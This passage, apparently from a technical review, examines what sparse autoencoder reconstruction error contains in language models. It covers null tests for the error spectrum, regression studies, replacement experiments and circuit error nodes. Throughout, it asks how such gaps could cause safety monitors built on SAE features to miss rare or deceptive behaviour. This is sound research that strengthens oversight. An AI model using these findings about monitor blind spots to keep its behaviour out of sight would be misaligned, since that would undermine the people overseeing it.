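3. Remove dominant directions, such as those that massive activations produce, from the real errors and from every surrogate. A direction with half of the total variance can double the apparent noise level once its coordinates are shuffled, which hides weaker directions. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) notes that newer versions of parallel analysis, including sign flips, are still sensitive to large signals. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation is not a substitute. Zhou and Yin (2026), in *When Standardization Spreads Factor Variation Across the Spectrum*, prove that strong factors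 can then add uncertainty to the remaining eigenvalues even after a researcher drops the leading ones.

4. Compute the eigenvalues and U on the first half, then repeat the calculation for each null. Nineteen surrogates allow a test at the 5 percent level, and 99 allow one at 1 percent.

5. Take each outlying direction from the first half and measure the variance along it in the second. An ordinary standard error is enough for a direction fixed in advance, provided it treats texts as the independent units. In the example with text-level noise, the top direction from 150 texts would have a variance of about 2.7 in the first half and about 1.0 in the second. A real spike of θ = 0.2 would keep an excess of about 0.05, which is 12 standard errors if the tokens are independent. Keep the directions that recur.

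6. Test higher moments along the surviving directions, using Gaussian surrogates with the same covariance and the same variation in length. A surviving direction may also lead to one that variance doesn't reveal. Average the error vectors over tokens, weighting each by its squared projection on the surviving direction minus the mean of that square. In the main example of Conde Mendes and colleagues, this weighted average would point along the direction that PCA misses.

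7. Look at the tokens with the largest projections on each surviving direction, and check whether the projection separates texts with the behaviour from the matched texts. Give random directions and directions from the untrained network to the same human or automatic rater, without labels, since plausible explanations are easy to produce.

8. Run the model on x minus the part of e that lies in the surviving subspace, and compare the effect with that of removing a random subspace of the same dimension. The random subspace should also hold as much of the error's variance, because the choice of random baseline can decide the result. If 20 surviving directions have twice the average variance, 20 arbitrary ones remove only half as much error.

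### Outcomes and permitted conclusions

| Outcome | Permitted conclusion | What would not follow |
|---|---|---|
| No null rejected | The spectrum shows no structure strong enough to detect on these texts | The error is noise |
| Only the isotropic null rejected | Variances are unequal, lengths vary or tokens are correlated | The SAE missed features |
| Sign-flip null rejected, Gaussian-through-SAE null not rejected | The activations' covariance and the SAE's thresholds could account for the spectrum | The error contains no features |
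| Gaussian-through-SAE null rejected, untrained-network null not rejected | The error has further structure, which the text and architecture could supply | Training produced the structure |
| Outliers recur on new texts but not across seeds | The structure depends on one SAE's training run | The model represents something along those directions |
| All nulls rejected, and outliers recur on new texts and across seeds | SAEs of this design consistently leave out structure that depends on the model's training | The model uses the structure |
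| Removing the subspace changes the output more than matched random removals do | The model's output depends on the subspace on these texts | The subspace matters for safety |
| The projection separates the behaviour from matched controls on new texts | The error carries evidence of the behaviour | The reconstruction x̂ lacks the same evidence |

### Choices that could produce a false positive

The riskiest choice is probably which texts to use in step 1. If the deceptive examples all come from role-play prompts and the honest ones from encyclopedia articles, a direction for role-play will look like a direction for deception. It would pass every later step, including recurrence on the second half, because role-play and deception also occur together there.

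After seeing the result, a researcher could also change how many dominant directions to remove in step 3 and how to compare eigenvalues in step 4. Hong and colleagues applied parallel analysis to 5,000 quasar spectra. When they shuffled the data, they found 133 components by comparing each eigenvalue with the shuffled eigenvalue of the same rank, but one by comparing each with the largest shuffled eigenvalue. When they flipped signs instead, the same two comparisons gave four and two components.

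Repeating the test makes false positives more likely. A team that tried all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B at the 5 percent level would have an 88 percent chance of at least one false positive if the layers were independent. Step 7 can involve far more tests. Testing 50 directions against 100 labels takes 5,000 tests, of which about 250 would reach the 5 percent level by chance. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests, to 0.00001 here, keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5 percent but reduces power.

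Five SAEs trained from different seeds form ten pairs, but these are not ten independent results because each SAE belongs to four pairs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore treats pairwise statistics as dependent, and it compares each similarity score with one for random dictionaries. It found that SAEs with limited training had similarity within 1.5 percent of the random level, even though reconstruction appeared to have converged.

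Step 5 uses the second half of the texts to select directions, so testing those directions on the same texts in steps 6 to 8 would favour directions that scored well by chance. Using a third set of texts for those steps avoids this. The team can also write down its choice of layers, thresholds and comparisons before looking at the data, as Grozavescu and Girolami did for their terrain study.

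## Regression studies: how much of the error can be predicted

Most of the direct evidence about what SAE reconstruction error contains comes from regression. Engels and colleagues found that a linear map of the activation x predicts about half of the error vector e for some SAEs, and that a single linear probe predicts most of the variation in the error's size. They argue that much of the error consists of features the SAEs haven't learned yet. This is probably true of part of the error, but the regressions are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because a linear map can also predict error that contains no missing features.

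### Three regressions

The experiments used 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a similar open collection for Llama 3.1 8B. Engels and colleagues fitted each regression on a random 150,000 of the running example's 247,000 activations and scored it on the other 97,000. The score, R², is the share of the target's variance that the regression predicts. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the mean.

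They predicted the size of the error from the activation, the error vector from the activation, and the error size of a large SAE from that of a small one:

‖e‖² ≈ a·x + a₀

e ≈ Bx + b₀

‖e_large‖² ≈ c‖e_small‖²

The regressions fit the vector a, the matrix B, the number c and the offsets by least squares. R² was between 0.70 and 0.95 for error size and between 0.15 and 0.72 for the error vector. For the error vector, R² fell as SAEs got wider or used more active features. Small SAEs predicted the error sizes of larger ones well, though less well as the gap in width grew. Wider SAEs therefore mostly have large errors on the same tokens as narrower ones.

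These scores may be somewhat too high, because a random split by token puts all 300 texts in both the training and test sets. The scores can therefore partly reflect patterns specific to individual texts. Ordinary overfitting isn't much of a worry with 150,000 training activations.

### What a predictable size means

For Gemma 2 9B, the full activation predicted the size of the error considerably better than any of four simpler quantities: the token's identity, the number of active features, the length of the activation and the model's prediction loss. In the first few layers, however, token identity did better.

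Missing features would explain this. Suppose e is a sum of perpendicular features, where feature i is either absent or present with a fixed strength sᵢ. Let a be the sum of all the feature directions, each multiplied by its sᵢ. Each active feature then adds sᵢ² to both a·x and ‖e‖², so a·x predicts ‖e‖² perfectly, provided the rest of x is perpendicular to these features. If the strengths vary, the prediction is imperfect but still good. For Poisson-distributed strengths with mean 1, Engels and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73, but this is an arithmetic error, and their formula gives 0.90, or an R² of 0.82.

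Noise can also pass this test. Suppose the error is isotropic Gaussian noise in 3,584 dimensions, with a variance of 1 per dimension on prose and 2 on computer code, and half the tokens are code. Squared error lengths then cluster tightly around 3,584 for prose and 7,168 for code. A probe that recognises code could predict them with an R² of about 0.99, although the error contains no features. The high scores for error size are therefore good evidence that the size depends on context, but not of much more.

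### Linear and nonlinear error

The vector regression splits the error into a linear part, Bx + b₀, and a nonlinear remainder. The nonlinear FVU is the variance of this remainder divided by the total variance of x.

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU is roughly constant across widths at a fixed L0. For the 9B SAE with 16,000 features and an L0 of about 60, the linear and nonlinear parts of the error are about equal, each around 15 percent of the variance of x. If the nonlinear part stays at 15 percent, a million-feature SAE with a total FVU of 0.22 has a linear part of only about 7 percent. Engels and colleagues saw the same pattern on individual tokens. At other layers the nonlinear part shrinks somewhat with width, although there are few SAEs to compare.

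Their explanation uses the model of e described earlier, in which the error consists of unlearned features, a dense remainder and the SAE's mistakes. A linear map can pick out unlearned features if they occupy roughly their own subspace, so the linear part shrinks as the SAE learns them. The SAE's mistakes come from a nonlinear encoder, so they are mostly in the nonlinear part, and a wider dictionary doesn't reduce them much.

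To test this, the researchers needed data with known components, so they treated the reconstructions of a Gemma Scope SAE as if they were activations, passed them through the SAE again, and hid some of its features. They added noise to the input to represent the dense remainder, and this noise had a correlation of 0.98 with their estimate of that remainder. They also added noise to the output to represent the SAE's mistakes, and this noise had a correlation of 0.90 with the nonlinear estimate.

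The test failed on a different kind of synthetic data, sparse sums of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Even without noise, the nonlinear part rose and then fell as more features were hidden, instead of staying constant.

A short calculation explains the failure. Suppose the hidden features make up the same fraction q of the variance in every direction. If they overlap too much with the visible features for a linear map to separate the two, the best linear prediction of the error is q times the activation x. This prediction accounts for q² of the total variance. The rest of the error, q(1 − q), is counted as nonlinear, and it is largest when half the variance is hidden. Hidden linear features can therefore produce a lot of "nonlinear" error.

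Unlearned features can even keep the nonlinear part of the error constant. In a made-up example, 45 percent of the variance lies in directions where a wider SAE lowers the unexplained share from 0.63 to 0.43, and the unexplained share stays at 0.05 in the other directions. Total FVU falls from 0.31 to 0.22, as it does at layer 20, while the nonlinear part stays at 13 to 14 percent. All of the error in this example could come from unlearned features. The flat line in the real data is therefore compatible with a fixed amount of SAE mistakes but doesn't establish it.

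Shi and colleagues warn in their survey that the split depends on one linear predictor, so the remainder need not consist of nonlinear features. They also point out that the R² for the error vector is an average over coordinates, not the share of total error variance predicted. Suppose one coordinate has an error variance of 99 and an R² of 0.1, and another has a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.9. The average R² is 0.5, but the regression predicts only about 11 percent of the total error variance. The claim that "about half" of the error is predictable needs this qualification.

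### Predictable error with nothing missing

The dictionary error is a deterministic function of x, so it is not surprising that x predicts it. How well a *linear* function predicts it does need explaining, and some explanations don't involve missing features.

The simplest reason the error can be predictable is shrinkage. Suppose x has mean zero and the SAE returns x̂ = 0.9x. Then the error is e = 0.1x, which a linear map predicts perfectly from x. Its squared norm is also predictable, because ‖e‖² = 0.01‖x‖² and Engels and colleagues found that a linear probe predicts ‖x‖² almost perfectly. Yet no information is lost, since dividing x̂ by 0.9 recovers x exactly. The FVU here is only 1 percent, but the argument works for any amount of shrinkage. With x̂ = 0.55x, the FVU is about 20 percent, and a linear probe on x̂ would still do as well as one on x.

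If B only corrected for uniform shrinkage, the predicted error would point in the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity near 1. Engels and colleagues measured a similarity of around 0.5, so B does something else as well. *Resurrecting the Salmon* calculated the single factor by which rescaling x̂ would most reduce the error. For Gemma Scope, this factor was close to 1, so there was little uniform shrinkage to correct.

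That is consistent with the finding that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10 percent shorter than the activations. Suppose an SAE omits a part of x that holds 19 percent of its squared length and is perpendicular to the rest, which the SAE reproduces perfectly. The reconstruction is then also 10 percent shorter than x, but rescaling it would only make it worse.

However, the cosine check does not rule out uneven shrinkage. For example, x might be the sum of two perpendicular parts, x_A and x_B, with a quarter of its squared length in x_B. If the reconstruction is x̂ = x_A + 0.3x_B, the error is 0.7x_B, and its cosine similarity with x is exactly 0.5. The cosine would be the same if the SAE left out x_B completely, because it doesn't depend on the length of the error. The difference matters a lot for a monitor, because a linear probe can recover a shrunken x_B from the reconstruction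 by giving it more weight, but can't recover x_B if the SAE left it out.

Some training objectives cause uneven shrinkage directly. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies the optimum of the classic objective, the squared error plus 2λ times the sum of the feature strengths. For an active feature with direction w, setting the derivative with respect to its strength to zero gives w·e = λ, so the error e has a positive component along the direction of each active feature. Gemma Scope penalises the number of active features instead, so this equation doesn't apply to it, but projecting e onto the active features would be an easy further check.

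### Predictable noise

Noise in the activation is part of x, so a linear map of x can predict it too, even though "noise" in a regression usually means the part that can't be predicted.

Suppose the error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction along some direction, as it should roughly be for an SAE that doesn't shrink its output. Since x = x̂ + e, the covariance of e with x along that direction equals the variance of e. Predicting e from the same component of x then gives

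R² = var(e)² / (var(x) var(e)) = var(e) / var(x)

which is the FVU in that direction. Using the rest of x can only improve the fit. A dictionary with an FVU of 0.31 in every direction would therefore have an R² of at least 0.31, whatever its error contained. In the earlier example of Gaussian activations and an SAE that ignores values below 2, the R² is 0.87, although the activations have no sparse features at all.

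The right baseline for R² is therefore the FVU rather than zero. The 16,000-feature SAE has an R² of about 0.5 and an FVU of about 0.31, so only the excess of about 0.19 needs further explanation. That excess suggests that the SAE reconstructs some directions much worse than others, which could be due to missing features or to an SAE's ordinary tendency to neglect directions with little variance. The baseline also gives a simple reason why R² falls as SAEs get wider or less sparse, since their FVU falls too.

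Wider SAEs learn part of the error, which is better evidence that the error is not pure noise. Increasing the number of features from 16,000 to a million lowers the FVU at layer 20 by about 29 percent, roughly twice the fall expected for Gaussian noise. The directions that wider SAEs learn from the error must have some structure, either as sparse features or as finer pieces of curved features.

### Dictionaries trained on the error

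Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the 16,000-feature SAE's error. The SAE for the linear part left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part left 59 percent. They asked a language model to describe 1,000 features from each SAE and to predict from the descriptions where each feature fires. The predictions scored about 5 percentage points higher for features from the linear part.

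Both results support the view that the linear part contains more unlearned features, but the differences are small and all of the error came from one SAE. I put more weight on how well both new SAEs did. They captured 46 and 41 percent of the error they were trained on, while the best 60 of 16,384 random directions would capture only about 15 percent of isotropic noise in 3,584 dimensions. Unequal variances across directions could account for some of the gap, so the covariance-matched control described earlier would be useful.

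An SAE trained on the error can perform well without learning any new features. For example, an SAE trained on 0.1x would do as well as one trained on x and would learn the same features. Something similar could happen with the nonlinear error. Because x predicts itself perfectly, the nonlinear error equals the best linear prediction of x̂ from x, minus x̂. Since x̂ is a sparse sum of the original features, the new SAE may partly relearn those features with their signs reversed. Comparing its feature directions with those in the original dictionary would show how much this happens.

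The researchers tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear error, with limited success. They first replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that searches for a good combination of the existing features on each token. This lowered total FVU by 3 to 5 percent but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Poor feature selection in the encoder therefore explains little of the error, unless gradient pursuit has many of the same flaws. They then used SAE reconstructions of the model components that feed into layer 20 to predict the error. These reconstructions predicted 6 to 10 percent of the total error and 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear part, so other SAEs already capture some of the information that the layer-20 SAE misses.

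The dense remainder is harder to assess. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that features active on more than a tenth of tokens are often meaningful, so the remainder may be more than noise. But none of these regressions separates a meaningful dense signal from a meaningless one, since both can be linear in x.

### Recovering the error in a chosen domain

If the error contains features that are too rare for an ordinary SAE to learn, training on text where they are common should recover them. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, tried this with a second SAE that reads x and predicts the error of an existing one. It has just 1,024 features and adds about five active features per token. They trained it on a billion tokens from each of three domains, and the last column here follows from their figures:

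| Text | Model | Variance explained before | Variance explained after | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen-2.5-7B | 57% | 72% | 34% |
| Chemistry | Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 70% | 34% |
| Russian | Qwen-2.5-7B | 46% | 73% | 50% |
| Russian | Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 71% | 16% |
| UN debates | Qwen-2.5-7B | 69% | 77% | 26% |
| UN debates | Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 76% | 27% |

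This is the best evidence here for sparse features that the first SAE did not learn. A few extra features remove a quarter or more of the error in five of the six cases, and the new features resemble the old ones less than features from the team's other methods do. On general text, the second SAE changed the results by less than 1 percent.

The choice of text seems to matter more than training on the error itself. Adding 1,024 randomly initialised features to the original SAE and training only the new features on UN debates explained the same 77 percent of the variance, with about three more active features per token.

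Some of the recovered error may still be the old SAE's mistakes on unfamiliar text. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfy the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their own training data, but increasingly fail them as the data differs more from it. A single feature that fires on every Russian token could remove a lot of error by correcting a constant offset, without adding any detail about the text.

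*Resurrecting the Salmon* used a more compute-intensive method, training whole SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical text. These explained 15 to 20 percent more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs, and a linear map predicted less of their error. The paper concludes that the medical SAEs had captured the linear structure and left a smaller, mostly nonlinear remainder. The better reconstruction supports the claim about missing medical features, but the lower predictability adds little further support because R² tends to fall whenever FVU does.

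### Rare concepts and seed examples

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used a small set of examples of a chosen concept to search the language model's training text for similar passages, then fine-tuned an existing SAE on the results. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of examples to find 13.9 million tokens of training text. The specialised SAE had features associated with many more of the rare physics words than an SAE fine-tuned on general text.

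They also changed the training loss so that badly reconstructed tokens count for more:

L_t = (1/t) log(average of e^(tL))

Here L is the ordinary loss on one example, e is the base of the natural logarithm, and t sets how much emphasis high-loss examples get. If 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10, the ordinary average is 1.09, but L_t is about 5.4 at t = 1 and approaches 10 as t grows. In a small test model, a very large t lowered the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. This trade is sensible for a safety team, even though it would make FVU worse.

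The practical test used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. Deleting gender-related features to reduce this reliance raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 24.4 to 76.0 percent with ordinary SAEs and to 88.5 percent with specialised SAEs. Retraining the classifier afterwards raised accuracy to 89.0 and 89.5 percent, nearly closing the gap between the two kinds of SAE.

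Muhamed and colleagues then cut the ordinary SAEs to an eighth of their width to ensure that features were missing. Worst-group accuracy was 48.6 percent, and specialising the narrow SAEs raised it to 78.8 percent. A dictionary can therefore lack features that matter for a task, and targeted training can recover much of what is lost. Because someone has to supply the seed examples, the method can help a safety team find more of a behaviour it already has examples of, but it helps much less with behaviours nobody has thought to look for.

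### Removing what earlier layers predict

Much of a layer's activation is a lightly changed copy of an earlier layer's. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear map with an offset from the earlier layer to the later one, subtracts the map's prediction, and trains the later SAE on what remains. It adds the prediction back when reconstructing the activation. Delisle and Tan similarly kept one dominant direction outside the dictionary.

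In Pythia-1.4B, the new SAEs explained 78 to 86 percent of the original variance, compared with 82 to 90 percent for ordinary SAEs. But when the researchers replaced four layers with reconstructions made from clean activations, the model's predictions degraded less with the new SAEs. This suggests that ordinary SAEs use some of their capacity on information that earlier layers already supply, which is a limitation of the SAEs rather than a sign of noise in the activations.

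The new features were also more useful for reading labelled properties such as a text's topic. With 40 active features per token, probes limited to five features reached 87.9 percent accuracy on the new features and 84.9 percent on those of ordinary SAEs. Poduval and colleagues found that this advantage almost disappeared at 320 active features.

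## Replacement and circuit experiments: what the error does in the model

Regression can show that the dictionary error e is predictable, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers delete e while the model is running and measure how the output changes. In GPT-2 small, deleting e does at least twice as much harm as a random vector of the same length, and Gemma 2 2B largely loses one grammatical skill when e is deleted from most of its layers. The cause is less clear, because the reconstruction x̂ may lack information the model needs, or it may just be an unfamiliar input that the later layers handle badly.

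### Running the model on reconstructions

In the basic experiment, the model processes a text as usual up to the layer that the SAE reconstructs. The researcher then replaces each token's activation x with its reconstruction x̂, runs the remaining layers, and compares the new predictions with the original ones.

There are two common measures of the damage. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. KL divergence compares the whole set of predictions:

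KL(P‖Q) = sum over tokens of P(token) × log(P(token) / Q(token))

Here P is the original prediction and Q is the prediction after the replacement. Suppose the model originally gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, "dog" 0.4 and "fox" 0.1, and the replacement swaps the values for "dog" and "fox". If the next word is "cat", the cross-entropy loss on that token doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.42. KL is therefore more sensitive to changes in the model's behavior, while cross-entropy measures how well the model still predicts text.

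### Why "loss recovered" flatters a dictionary

Loss increases are hard to compare between models, so many papers report a normalised score:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_original)

L_ablated is the loss when the researcher replaces the activation with something uninformative, usually a vector of zeros. If the original loss is 2, zeroing the activation raises it to 12, and substituting the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 3, the score is 90 percent. Yet the rise from 2 to 3 means that the typical probability of the correct token has fallen from 13.5 to 5 percent. The score is high only because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

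The score also depends on the choice of ablation. Shi and colleagues point out that some benchmarks replace the activation with zeros and others with the mean activation, so their scores need to be interpreted separately. If the mean activation gave a loss of 7 in the example, the same SAE would score 80 percent.

Training compute gives a better sense of scale. In 2024, Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on reconstructions from their SAE with 16 million features. The resulting loss matched that of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. This is now a historical figure for one dictionary and one old model, but it shows how much damage a good score can hide. Suppose a model's loss depends on the share s of its training compute as

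loss = 1.7 + 0.3 × s^(−0.15)

These numbers are made up, although the shape is realistic for a large model. With full compute the loss is 2, as in the example, and the formula converts other losses into compute:

| Loss with the SAE | Loss recovered, zero ablation | Loss recovered, mean ablation | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 90% | 80% | less than 0.01% |
| 2.50 | 95% | 90% | about 0.1% |
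| 2.12 | 98.8% | 97.6% | about 10% |

No real curve would be accurate as far down as the first row. But the seemingly modest improvement from 90 to 98.8 percent corresponds to a more than thousandfold difference in compute.

Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how SAE reconstructions affect a model's benchmark accuracy. They wrote that SAEs generally considered good recovered 80 to 99 percent of the loss relative to zero ablation, but that recovering only 80 percent reduced a model's performance to that of a much smaller one. On 1,000 passages from Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's final word, the unmodified GPT-2 small got 26.6 percent right. Substituting SAE reconstructions lowered accuracy only a little at early layers and appreciably more at late layers.

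The passages that the altered model got wrong had about the same reconstruction error as those it got right, so in this test the size of e was a poor guide to its effect. The SAEs also failed badly on tokens beyond the 128th, because Bloom had trained them on 128-token contexts. Anyone who plans to monitor long conversations with SAEs should check for this failure.

### Is the error worse than random noise?

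In 2024 the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee tested whether dictionary error changes a model's predictions more than its length alone would explain. Gurnee replaced each activation x in GPT-2 small with its reconstruction, and separately with a random point at the same distance from x. At every layer of the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the predictions more, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large.

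Controls ruled out several simple explanations for the gap. The reconstructions were somewhat shorter than the original activations, but this did not account for it. Correlated errors building up across tokens did not explain it either, since replacing only one token in each context still gave more than twice the KL divergence of the random substitution. The whole distribution had shifted, so the gap was not due to a few extreme cases. Individual tokens still varied widely, and many reconstructions did no more harm than a random vector. The gap was smaller for SAEs trained inside the attention layers, where the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

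If e were isotropic noise, subtracting it from x would be a random substitution, and the two kinds of replacement should do equal damage. The experiment is therefore good evidence against isotropic noise. Gurnee drew a stronger conclusion, calling the errors "pathological" and suggesting that SAEs might be missing important parts of what the model had learned.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) later challenged this comparison in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They perturbed activations near the start of GPT-2 small and found that isotropic random directions changed the output much less than random directions with the same covariance as real activations. An isotropic perturbation therefore has an unusually small effect, and almost any perturbation that resembles an activation will look harmful beside it.

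Unlike Heimersheim and Mendel, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested SAE errors in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, using Gurnee's SAEs and several others. They compared the SAE error with two new perturbations of the same length: the difference between two real activations from unrelated text, and the difference between two Gaussian vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations. On average, both did roughly as much damage as the SAE error. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why.

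They also found a flaw in Heimersheim and Mendel's earlier experiments, which had moved x towards another activation y. The direction y − x contains −x, so moving along it weakens everything x represents and does more damage than adding an unrelated difference of the same length. Once neither baseline contained −x, differences between real activations had almost the same effect as differences between Gaussian vectors. Heimersheim later added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in its claim that real directions are special.

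### Why covariance makes such a difference

For a small change δ to an activation, the KL divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to each direction. Let C be the covariance of the activations. A random δ of length ε then causes an average KL of about

½ε² × tr(F)/d if δ is isotropic

½ε² × tr(FC)/tr(C) if δ has the covariance of real activations

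The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second expression is larger whenever the model is more sensitive along directions where its activations vary more, which seems likely in a trained network.

It doesn't take much to produce Gurnee's ratio. Suppose a tenth of the directions hold half of the variance and also half of the sensitivity. Each of these directions has five times the average of both, and each of the others has about 0.56 times the average. The ratio is then

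0.1 × 5 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.56 ≈ 2.8

which is well inside the range from 2.2 to 4.5. The vectors in this calculation are Gaussian and contain no features.

The approximation only holds for small changes. Heimersheim and Mendel found that rotating a real activation in a random direction hardly affected the output until the angle reached about 40 degrees, after which the effect grew quickly. But the argument only requires the model to be more sensitive to some directions than to others.

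Together, the experiments suggest that e acts like ordinary variation in the activations. This is only partly reassuring, because ordinary variation carries the model's information. If activations are sums of true features, the difference between two activations is also a sum of true features, with some signs reversed. An error that does as much damage as such a difference could easily be full of features. However, the Gaussian vectors did just as much damage without containing any. Average KL at a fixed length can't distinguish the two cases, so the replies remove Gurnee's reason for thinking the errors are peculiar but don't establish what the errors contain.

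These baselines also use the covariance of x rather than that of e. SAEs reconstruct the directions of highest variance best, so the variance of e is probably spread more evenly across directions. A closer control would use random vectors with the covariance of e. If e still did more damage than those vectors, the excess would have to come from how e depends on the particular token.

### Damage and missing information

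Engels and colleagues tested the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They ran the model on the reconstruction x̂ plus one part at a time and measured how much of the SAE's loss increase disappeared. They then compared this recovery with the part's length and with the share of variance it restored. Both parts recovered about as much as expected from these two measures, though the linear part perhaps recovered slightly more.

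So neither part of the error is harmless, including the nonlinear part, which might otherwise have been dismissed as an artifact of the encoder. But a rise in loss is weak evidence that the reconstruction lacks information, because the later layers were trained on x and are not retrained on x̂. For example, if an SAE only shrinks part of x, the model's predictions would probably get worse, even though a linear probe trained on x̂ could still recover that part.

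A monitor is like the probe here, because a team trains it on the reconstruction or the features. In such cases the loss increase overstates what the monitor would miss, but for rare behaviour it understates it. If an SAE omits a feature that fires on one token in a million, and the omission raises the loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss rises by 0.000005, which no replacement experiment on ordinary text would detect.

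The damage also depends on what the SAE was trained to preserve. Lee and Heimersheim examined "end-to-end" SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. Their errors are large but do little harm. When the researchers lengthened these errors, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. (Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.) End-to-end training apparently moves the error into directions that have little effect on the output. This is a drawback for monitoring, because such training does little to preserve a sign of bad behaviour that the model doesn't itself use.

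A more informative experiment would run the model on x̂ + e′, where e′ is the error from an unrelated token. The later layers would then receive a vector of more typical length, but with the wrong error in it. If the loss stayed high, the specific content of e would matter, whereas a return to normal would mean that an error with similar general properties was mostly enough. The swap could confound the result, because e and x̂ may be correlated and it would break that correlation. Circuit researchers have done something similar by exchanging errors between sentences that differ in a single known respect.

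### What happens when a circuit loses its error nodes

A circuit graph uses arrows to show how features influence one another on a given prompt. Its error nodes hold whatever the dictionaries left out at each layer and token. Including these nodes makes the graph match the model's output on that prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the output.

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how much a graph relies on its error nodes by removing them. Their method, Sparse Feature Circuits, builds graphs from SAE features. As Shi and colleagues report, removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the circuit, while removing those for attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, the other main component of a transformer layer) disrupted it less. A likely reason is that the residual stream carries everything the earlier layers have computed,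 so an error there affects much more than an error in one component's output.

A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B in *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* Their task was agreement between a verb and a distant subject. After "The girls that the assistants hate", for example, the model should prefer "go" to "goes". The team measured how faithful a circuit C is to the full model M as

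F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one, in logits (scores before conversion to probabilities). The symbol ∅ stands for the model with every node fixed at its average value. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model.

The team fixed the residual-stream errors on the last token at their averages in all but the final two layers. Faithfulness fell to 0.13, although the features could still respond as usual. Restoring about 25 features in later layers (18 and 19) to their values in the unmodified model raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the variant of the experiment.

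This suggests that the earlier errors mostly help the model compute something that later dictionaries do represent. That would help a monitor that reads several layers, because information hidden in the error at layer 12 might be visible in the features at layer 18. The recovery doesn't prove this explanation because, as the team points out, the errors could also affect the answer through other routes, and restoring these features might compensate for the loss of those routes.

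Another possibility is that the reconstructions are unfamiliar inputs, so the later layers fail to compute features they would normally compute. Exchanging errors between sentences gave evidence that this is not the whole explanation. When the team replaced an error node's value with its value from the matching sentence with the other grammatical number, the model shifted towards the other verb form. An unfamiliar input might disrupt the model's computation, but there is no reason for it to shift the output towards that particular verb form. The error therefore seems to carry information about the subject. Among these experiments, this is the most direct evidence that the model uses information in the error, though x̂ may carry the same information.

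The damage also depends on how many layers have their errors removed. Removing them from a short run of early layers had little effect, while removing them from layers 11 to 18 reduced faithfulness to about 0.3. Setting the errors to zero is equivalent to running on plain reconstructions. With the errors set to zero, restoring 100 features in layers 16 to 19 brought faithfulness back to 1.0. This was surprising because the team had expected zeros to be more disruptive than averages.

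These are preliminary results on one grammatical task, and the faithfulness score is unstable. On some prompts the model barely favors either verb form, so the denominator of F is close to zero and the score can be very large or negative. When the team kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model was confident, the average score of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The 0.53 average is also misleading, because the circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

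### How much influence runs through the error

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, measured the role of error nodes across many prompts. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder's error is the part of the MLP output that it fails to predict. This differs from the dictionary error of a residual-stream SAE but has the same role in a graph. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs.

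The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent. Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP with the transcoder's output without adding back the errors, which therefore accumulated over 17 layers. The model's top prediction then matched the original's on 50 percent of prompts. They deliberately made the test hard by choosing prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80 percent confident.

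To measure influence, they take the absolute strength of every arrow in a graph and scale the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^(−1) − I

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that flows from the prompt's tokens through features alone, rather than starting at an error node. It was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for a set of ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features. The completeness score is the share of direct inputs to important nodes that comes from something other than error nodes. It was almost equal for the two designs, at 0.80 and 0.78 respectively.

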